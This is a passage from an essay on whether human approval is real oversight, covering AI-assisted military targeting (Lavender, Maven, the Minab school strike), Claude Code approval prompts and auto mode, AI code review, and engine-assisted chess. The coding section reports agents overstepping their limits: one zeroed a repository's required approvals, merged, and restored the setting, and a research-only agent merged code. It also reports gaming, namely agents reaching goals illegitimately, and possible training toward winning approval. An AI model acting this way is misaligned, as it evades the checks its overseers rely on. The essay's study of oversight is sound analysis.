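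Maven had also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. The New York Times (2026) reported that in the Iran war Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if officials call a site a target only after a person has put it on the official list. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By June a government legal brief described Grok, a rival model, as part of the same program, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

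Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that month that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. That describes formal authority, but the software may already have influenced which sites the approving officer sees, in what order, and which plan is attached to each.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Their account, republished by Progressive Hub, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. According to the summary in Fortune (2024), the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior operatives and assessed each of them thoroughly. With Lavender it marked tens of thousands of people.

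Early in the war, officers did not have to check why the program had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally gave each target about "20 seconds". They used that time to make sure the target was male.

Twenty seconds is about 17 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but what the officers looked at matters more. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's output and concluded that it was 90% accurate. Suppose the program marks 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and 90 of those 100 are men. An officer who checks only for sex catches the ten women and approves the 90 men, so she detects 10% of the errors. A script that looked up each person's sex would do equally well. Spending an hour on each person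 instead of 20 seconds would not improve her result, because nothing she looks at could tell her that a man is not a militant.

If this account is right, the officers ratified Lavender's selections, and the effective decision-makers were the commanders who approved it for wide use. Those commanders knew from the sample that about one in ten people would be wrongly marked, and they judged this error rate acceptable.

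They were also relying on the error rate not rising. Intelligence officers told reporters that their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets. One way to get more is to accept people with lower ratings. That would raise the share of mistakes, and an officer who checked only the target's sex would not notice. The boss in the Aghion–Tirole example ran the same risk with her adviser.

The IDF, Israel's military, says it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. According to The Washington Times (2024), it denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and says analysts must independently examine and verify each target. In a reply to the Guardian quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

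Part of this denial directly contradicts the officers, since a program that rates people as likely militants does more than store records. The rest could be true even if the officers' account is accurate, because an army can order its analysts to examine every target independently while the analysts, under pressure for more targets, spend 20 seconds on each. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Records of how long each approval took, and of how many marked names the officers rejected, would do much to settle the matter.

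Six people's accounts of their own work are good evidence of what happened in their units, though the six are anonymous and spoke to one team of journalists. Separately, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even a careful analyst could repeat a tool's mistake if they examined the target using only the same data.

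### How long a review takes

The US and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target and that mistakes will follow.

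Numbers like these make it tempting to conclude that nobody can have reviewed anything. The arithmetic doesn't support that.

| Review per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed, on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 84 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 334 |

A large military can find 14 reviewers. Over the 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, which five people could review at ten minutes each. If the work starts early, 12 people working 12-hour days could spend four hours on each of 1,000 targets and finish in four weeks. Many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that the US had compiled over decades, so the number of strikes in a day is weak evidence of how long anybody had spent on them.

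Ten minutes may be far too short. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, describes reams of intelligence for each target, some of it several years old, and hundreds of new locations that planners added to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Qualified reviewers are also in shorter supply than time. But commanders can choose to fix this shortage or work around it, for example by striking fewer targets on the first day.

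The same calculation applies to Lavender. If it marked 30,000 people, 14 reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each of them within a month. The number of names therefore did not require the army to keep reviews to the reported 20 seconds.

Sometimes the enemy does determine how quickly operators must decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members, because the system had classified it as an incoming missile. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is diving towards it has very little time to decide whether to fire, and a Defense Science Board task force later reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That was defensible against a heavy missile attack, but there were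 far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the Patriots' airspace.

When the target is a fixed site on a list, such as a building, the planners set the deadline and can move it, because the target is not an incoming attack.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

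The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. An officer from outside US Central Command, which runs the war, reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation report in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The account below therefore relies on leaks, and the leakers may have had reasons to blame somebody else.

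Three explanations recur, and news reports often run them together.

Every account agrees that the intelligence was outdated. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016. According to The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange information. The main targeting database still listed the location as a military site.

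This mistake could have happened without AI, because a reviewer working from the old record on paper would have approved the same target, however long she spent on it. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, because a search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. Human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing new images to old ones, they had little reason to doubt it.

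The targeting platform contained alerts that told users to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to Cohen's sources in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

If so, Minab was in one respect the opposite of rubber-stamping, because people with the authority to act on the software's correct warning overruled it. The commanders were the effective decision-makers on whether to check again. Officers further down the chain, who approved individual strikes, may never have had a real opportunity to reconsider. In the commanders' defence, the alert apparently showed only that the information was old. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert, it would not have distinguished the one that had become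 a school.

Reliance on AI is the least certain explanation, and officials' accounts of it have changed. In March they told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. He noted that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would already have been on a list. By September, leaked accounts of the investigation mentioned AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

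Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if that is true, reliance on the software could have contributed. Maven could have displayed the database entry accurately, and officers could have assumed that somebody had confirmed it because it appeared in a modern system. Pilots in simulators have made a similar mistake with a false fire alarm. Faster planning could also have done harm without any software error, by making 1,000 strikes in a day feasible before anyone had updated the records for 1,000 sites.

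Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Linking the databases would deal with the first, and a rule against approving any target with an unresolved alert would deal with the second. If reliance on AI was a separate cause, officers would also need evidence from outside the system and enough time to use it. Requiring a human to make the final decision would have changed nothing, because that rule was already in force.

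### Meaningful human control

Since 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase became popular partly because nobody had defined it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a definition with two conditions.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If a fact should stop an attack, the attack stops. "System" here includes the people and procedures as well as the machine.
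- Tracing: it is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each strike, and neither is met just because someone does.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so the directive doesn't always require a person to judge each target. Because it governs weapons, it may not cover a program like Maven, which only proposes targets to people.

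Lavender, as the officers described it, fails the tracking condition. The fact that a particular man was not a militant was highly relevant, but it could not change the outcome at the approval step. The system did respond to its commanders' desire for many targets quickly, but the condition concerns relevant moral reasons, and the commanders' own law requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians. Lavender does better on the tracing condition, because responsibility leads past the officer who had 20 seconds to approve a target to the people who knew the estimated error rate and approved the system anyway.

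Under the Pentagon's wording, those same people could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement when they studied the sample and accepted its error rate. The directive doesn't bind Israel, so this only tests the wording. If analysts verify each target from independent evidence, as the IDF says, Lavender could satisfy both standards.

The Minab strike is a clearer failure of tracking. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the list had anyone identified it as a school, so the people running the system would have acted on the right reason. Satellite images and an analyst's note showed that it was a school, but that information never reached anyone who could stop the strike. Tracing is harder here than in the Lavender case. In CNN's account, responsibility traces to the senior commanders who bypassed the alerts. But a US official told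 Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. With responsibility spread over that many people, the strike may not trace to anyone who understood the whole process.

The Pentagon could say with some justification that Minab involved a great deal of human judgement, from the lawyers who examine target lists to the reviewers in the last two days. The Pentagon's phrase covers whether people had the opportunity to judge, but not whether they had current information. Sterz and colleagues would class the failure as one of epistemic access, a condition with no clear equivalent in the directive.

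The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated data as a failure to take those precautions. The test is what the attacker could have found out. The school could be found in ordinary satellite images and the building was not going to move, so it is difficult to see why checking was not feasible.

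### Checking after the strike

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that he worries more about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides. Without those checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

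The US military's procedure for such checks is called battle damage assessment. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, which his sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid repeating the mistake. A US official disputed part of this, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together.

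Full assessments would also show what share of wrongly listed targets reviewers catch, a figure missing from arguments about these systems. If, for example, reviewers had removed 300 wrongly listed sites before the strikes, and later analysis found that 100 of the 13,000 targets the US struck were also wrong, the reviewers would have caught 75% of the errors. Commanders could compare that rate between teams with more and less time, or with and without fresh imagery. The Pentagon has not published how many wrongly listed sites reviewers removed or how many of the targets struck were wrong.

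## Approving the work of coding agents

Anthropic publishes how often software developers reject requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, and has tested whether people notice a dangerous one. Armed forces don't publish how often their reviewers reject a target. A bad command usually does far less harm than a bad strike, but Anthropic's figures show in unusual detail how people respond to repeated requests for approval.

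### Where a developer can step in

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent plans a step, acts and observes the result. The program can include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval before continuing.

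Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to make the checkout page load faster. The agent might time the page, read the code behind it, edit a dozen files, run the shop's automated tests and fix whatever fails. The developer can affect the result at several points.

- Plan review: before changing anything, the agent can describe what it is going to do, and she can accept the plan or send it back.
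- Action prompts: the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file.
- Interruption: she can stop the agent while it works and redirect it.
- Code review: the finished change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the project's main code, and someone approves or refuses it.

A developer who turns off approval prompts moves from approver towards observer on the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed. Each prompt covers one action, whereas a pull request can cover hundreds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

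### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even careful users would approve most commands, because most are routine, but many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve commands automatically, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of sessions started with the prompts switched off.

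People probably push back on plans more than on individual commands because they can judge plans more easily. A developer knows what she wants, so she can tell whether a plan would deliver it. To judge a single command, she may have to find out which files it touches and who else uses them, possibly forty times in an afternoon.

Similarly, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the most common reasons for stopping an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

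The 39% is only an override rate. Some of those rejections may be requests for small changes, and nobody knows how many of the accepted plans were bad.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure a detection rate for action prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

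Anthropic also tested an automated check on the same commands, using a second AI model to decide whether each action could go ahead. The check had a detection rate of 89%, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

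The software check alone stopped 937 commands, and having a person review everything it let through would have raised that to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because the same commands were hard for both to catch.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Even so, Bainbridge's point about the limits of attention predicts a decline.

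The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than developers whose own files were at risk, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they can't show how well people distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. These problems could change the 13.6% figure considerably without closing the 75-point gap.

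Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the check, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

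### Longer runs

Experienced users let the agent do more between stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

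The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

Newer evidence concerns how much work an agent can finish rather than how long it runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, at about 12 hours, and the doubling time at about 129 days. In May 2026, when METR added an early measurement of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*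 that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon can finish a 12-hour task in much less time, since METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A day and a half of expert work can therefore arrive in an afternoon, which makes the reviewer's position harder. If checking the work took her a tenth as long as doing it by hand, she would need over an hour for each such task, and several agents may be working for her at once.

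### From actions to goals

As developers delegate larger tasks, their decisions shift from what the agent does next to what it should achieve. Anthropic tried to measure this in a study of 400,000 sessions by having a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, each instruction led to about 16 actions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

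This method counts every decision equally, but some execution decisions matter more than others. Suppose the agent speeds up the checkout page by storing prices for ten minutes instead of looking them up each time. Every test passes, but during a sale some customers pay the old price. Although the developer chose the goal, the agent made the choice that customers will complain about, much as the office manager's tax tool chose how to deduct the van.

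Approving every action wouldn't necessarily have given her that choice. She would have seen a request to edit a file in the shop's own code, which is harmless as a command. She could have caught the problem in a plan that mentioned stored prices, or in the finished code if she read that part. Claude Code does sometimes stop to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops in Anthropic's February data. But it has to recognize that there is a choice before it can offer her one.

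A developer who knows the shop well could have written "never show an old price" in her first instruction. The sessions suggest that this kind of knowledge helps. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in a success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Experts also delegated more, getting about 12 actions from each instruction, while novices got five.

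So delegating larger tasks doesn't always mean less human control. Here, it made a considerable difference who gave the instructions, and it would have made none if the person were just ratifying the agent's choices. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, and experts may bring tasks that are easier to specify.

Judging an agent by its results also has a weakness, because the agent can meet the stated goal in a way nobody intended. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs illegitimate. METR designs its tasks to have clear success criteria, whereas a request like "make the page faster" is much vaguer.

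### Reviewing the finished code

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. About half said they still carefully reviewed most or all of it. But 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. An action can do damage that never appears in the finished code, for instance by reading a password file.

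Developers who gave their agents more freedom also did not make up for it with other safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without looking closely. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The data are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues recruited the sample through social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

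*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of agents' bug fixes, compared with 8% to 14% for changes from human accounts. They therefore seem to save their attention for riskier changes. The share of agents' work that gets no review has been falling.

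When people do review agents' work, they seem to engage with it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human changes did, although projects merged those from the agents faster. However, research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing, and that people often steer the coding agent instead of inspecting its code themselves.

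An approval in the records may not come from a person. Adam Manji leads engineering at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines his team's records from a period when every change needed approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 changes to the main code had such an approval, but for 71 of them the only valid one came from an AI session using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the session. He kept no record of which were which, so he can no longer say who made each decision.

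The agents could also get around the approval rule. Once in September, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. A few weeks earlier, an agent told only to do research and report back had merged two changes. Both agents' accounts had permission to do these things, so nothing stopped them. Sterz and colleagues would say that the team's causal power over its agents was weaker than its rules implied.

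Manji's two engineers still found some of their reviewing worthwhile. One discovered a test that failed in three of five runs on his own computer, although the official check had passed. Both said review helped when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data, but added little when they only reread the code. An engineer who checks only the problems that a reviewing agent has reported may miss whatever the agent missed.

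Larger companies are moving in the same direction. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, while its engineers direct the work, set the intent and have final approval. O'Reilly reported that Anthropic still expected its engineers to understand every line, "for now". Manji writes that by October 2026 the company was merging over 30,000 changes a day and said its engineers reviewed the intent of a change rather than every line.

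### Whether she could still step in

In its February report, Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Its main evidence is that experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt more often. On this reading, they have shifted from checking each step to watching for trouble.

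Mitchell and colleagues think that using agents damages a user's ability to step in, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the user has to do her own work while following plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than she can read them. She starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code which passes its tests is correct. She loses track of what is going on and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, gradually loses the skill to take over.

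Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how rarely users object. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count her approval as success, training can favour agents that are good at getting approved, without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

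Like the other side, Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing people a complete unit of work instead of a string of prompts, and saving their attention for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides disagree about whether a developer who has let the agent run for an hour is still in a position to intervene.

The interruption figures don't settle this. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had got what they needed. More importantly, nobody counted the turns that went wrong without an interruption, so the 9% is another override rate. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if they were no more attentive.

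*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, gives some support to Anthropic's position. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7%, so they made most corrections after the agent had stopped. Correcting afterward works well when people can undo mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in its sample of a million.

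The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues is stronger on fatigue than on lost skill. The testers' falling detection rate fits the paper's account of fatigue within a session. The evidence for skill loss over months is mostly indirect, such as the fall in the number of growths the Polish colonoscopy doctors found. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a user judges the results of a search, whereas she must authorise an agent's actions while its plan is still running. That is a good reply when she supervises the agent as it works, but it is less convincing for finished code, which she can read and test at her own pace.

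Researchers could settle the question by planting a mistake in a long agent run on developers' own projects, seeing who notices in time to prevent harm, and testing the same developers again a year later. None of these studies did that. Even a good result for developers might not carry over to other professions. Anthropic and Reid et al. both note that software is unusually easy to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it works, while checking an agent's legal work takes a qualified lawyer.

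### When a second model approves

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, so a model now handles the prompts for many users. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version of auto mode. Routine steps such as reading files run without review. For actions that could do real damage, a separate model decides whether to block them based on the user's request and more than twenty rules, including rules on destroying data or sending it outside the company. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

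The second model determines whether a given command runs, but people shape its answers in advance. Anthropic wrote the default rules and chose how cautious the check should be, a company's administrators can add their own rules, and the developer's instructions affect what the model treats as authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
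| First pass, then a slower second look at whatever it blocked | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic released the version in the second row. It would block about 40 of every 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850, but it let through more of the dangerous ones. The figures for missed actions are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. A user who had switched off all her prompts gained a lot of protection, but Anthropic concedes that the release is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The commanders who accepted Lavender's estimated error rate made the same kind of decision with far more at stake. In both cases, someone other than the person at the approval step made the decision.

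At Cigna, the people who wrote the list were the effective decision-makers, because software applied it mechanically and anyone could have predicted the result. A model interprets its rules for each command, so the people who wrote them control its general policy but can't always predict what it will allow. The model therefore has real authority over individual cases.

This could still leave people with more control than the prompts did. A company can test a check with planted commands before adopting it, then decide once, with good evidence, whether its error rate is acceptable. A developer who refuses one dangerous command in seven nominally decides every case but has little effect. The test applies only to the version the company tried, so someone has to repeat it whenever the vendor updates the agent or the check. Companies also depend heavily on Anthropic for evidence, since it makes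 both the agent and the check and ran the largest comparison. But an outside tester, Apollo Research, also attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The same change has begun in code review. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewing agent that would not approve pull requests, because "that's still a human call". In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could authorise its AI reviewer to approve them. The setting is off by default. If an administrator turns it on and the project requires no other approval, an agent's change can reach the main code without anyone reading it. The administrator allowed changes of this kind but may never hear about this one.

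Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When a model handles the routine commands, people should see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those should be for dangerous commands, so reading them should be more worthwhile. But Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue could explain much, so showing people fewer prompts may not be enough.

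## Correspondence chess played with engines

Most of the approvers discussed so far lacked time, information or a reason to look closely. Correspondence chess players have all three. They play at a distance, once by postcard and now mostly through a web server, and a championship can take nearly three years. They may use engines, which are programs that search possible continuations and recommend a move. A player can study a recommendation for a week, compare it with another engine's, and then play something else.

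The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship. Its current rulebook (ICCF, 2026) requires players to "decide their own moves", but lets them first consult engines, books, databases of past games and endgame tablebases, which give the correct result for positions with seven or fewer pieces. It forbids only advice from other people, except teammates in team events. Players normally get 50 days for every ten moves and can save unused time, though days beyond the twentieth on a single move count double. Rated events must allow computers. The federation's rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win a majority (Doren, 2025, *Report of the Rules Director*).

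On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an engine used this way is at level 4, because the player has to enter every move himself.

### When people improved on the engines

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He later promoted Advanced Chess, in which each player can consult an engine, and some of the world's best players competed in it in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarises Kasparov's view of how the partnership changed. At first, people handled strategy and engines handled calculation. As engines improved, people moved towards "quality control", checking that the recommended moves served their own plans.

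From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments, which people could enter alone or with any computers they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that teams of a person and an engine consistently took first place, although engines were already stronger than any human.

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, estimated how much better the teams played from their moves, since winning a tournament doesn't show this. They used a later engine to evaluate each move and converted the size of the errors into a rating on the usual chess scale, where the best humans are at about 2800.

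| Who played | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human–engine teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

A lead of 121 points gives the teams an expected score of about 67% against the engines of their day. Engines alone played much longer games, and leaving out the late moves shrinks the lead to 56 points, or an expected score of about 58%. Even that may overstate what the people added, because the best teams ran several programs, often on several computers, while each engine in the comparison ran on a single processor core. The engines had more time per move, though. By 2013, engines playing alone had caught up to within the margin of error.

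Regan's earlier study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched the choices of a strong 2013 engine, but slightly less than half when he ranked them by average error.

Part of the explanation is probably that the teams steered their games into sharper positions, where only one move is good and any strong player will find it. Regan and colleagues calculated that a player rated 3050 would match the engine's first choice 65.0% of the time in the teams' positions and 59.5% of the time in the engines' own. The people were certainly making some of the decisions, because their games looked different from games between engines. An early analysis of a 2014 freestyle event found the same sharper style but no clear gain in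 quality over engines alone, so people were still influencing the play when their influence no longer clearly improved it.

### Looking past the engine's horizon

A chess engine can look only so far ahead before it has to estimate who is winning, a limit players call its horizon. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives examples from his own games of wins he found beyond this horizon.

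In one game, engines of the time ranked highest a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that it would let his opponent set up a blockade in the endgame and draw, so he moved a rook instead, which led to an endgame he could win. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move he had prepared before the game. The move appears to lose a piece, both at first glance and in an engine search of only a few moves. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position and played a different move.

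These are the winner's own examples, and he doesn't test whether an engine left running for days would have found the same moves. He does report that modern engines found serious errors in almost all of his old games.

Edwards had far less success in the world final. Against Sergey Osipov he chose an opening that Osipov had previously handled badly and that allowed long manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where Edwards thought engines were weakest. His plan required Osipov to push one pawn three squares. Getting him to make the first push took 37 moves, and Edwards reckoned the second would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried another approach, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

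Edwards won the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In a forum discussion of the results, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one commenter noted that only the last-place player had won or lost more than two games. The commenter checked the final positions of a couple of that player's losses with an engine, which rated them as even.

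### From twelve wins to none

Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of plus 12. Much later, the winner of the 24th championship had six wins and no losses in 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* lists three wins for the winner of that event, which began in 2015.

| World final | Winner's wins minus losses |
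|---|---|
| 5th | 12 |
| 24th | 6 |
| 29th | 3 |
| 32nd | 2 |
| 33rd | 0, apart from games forfeited when a player died |
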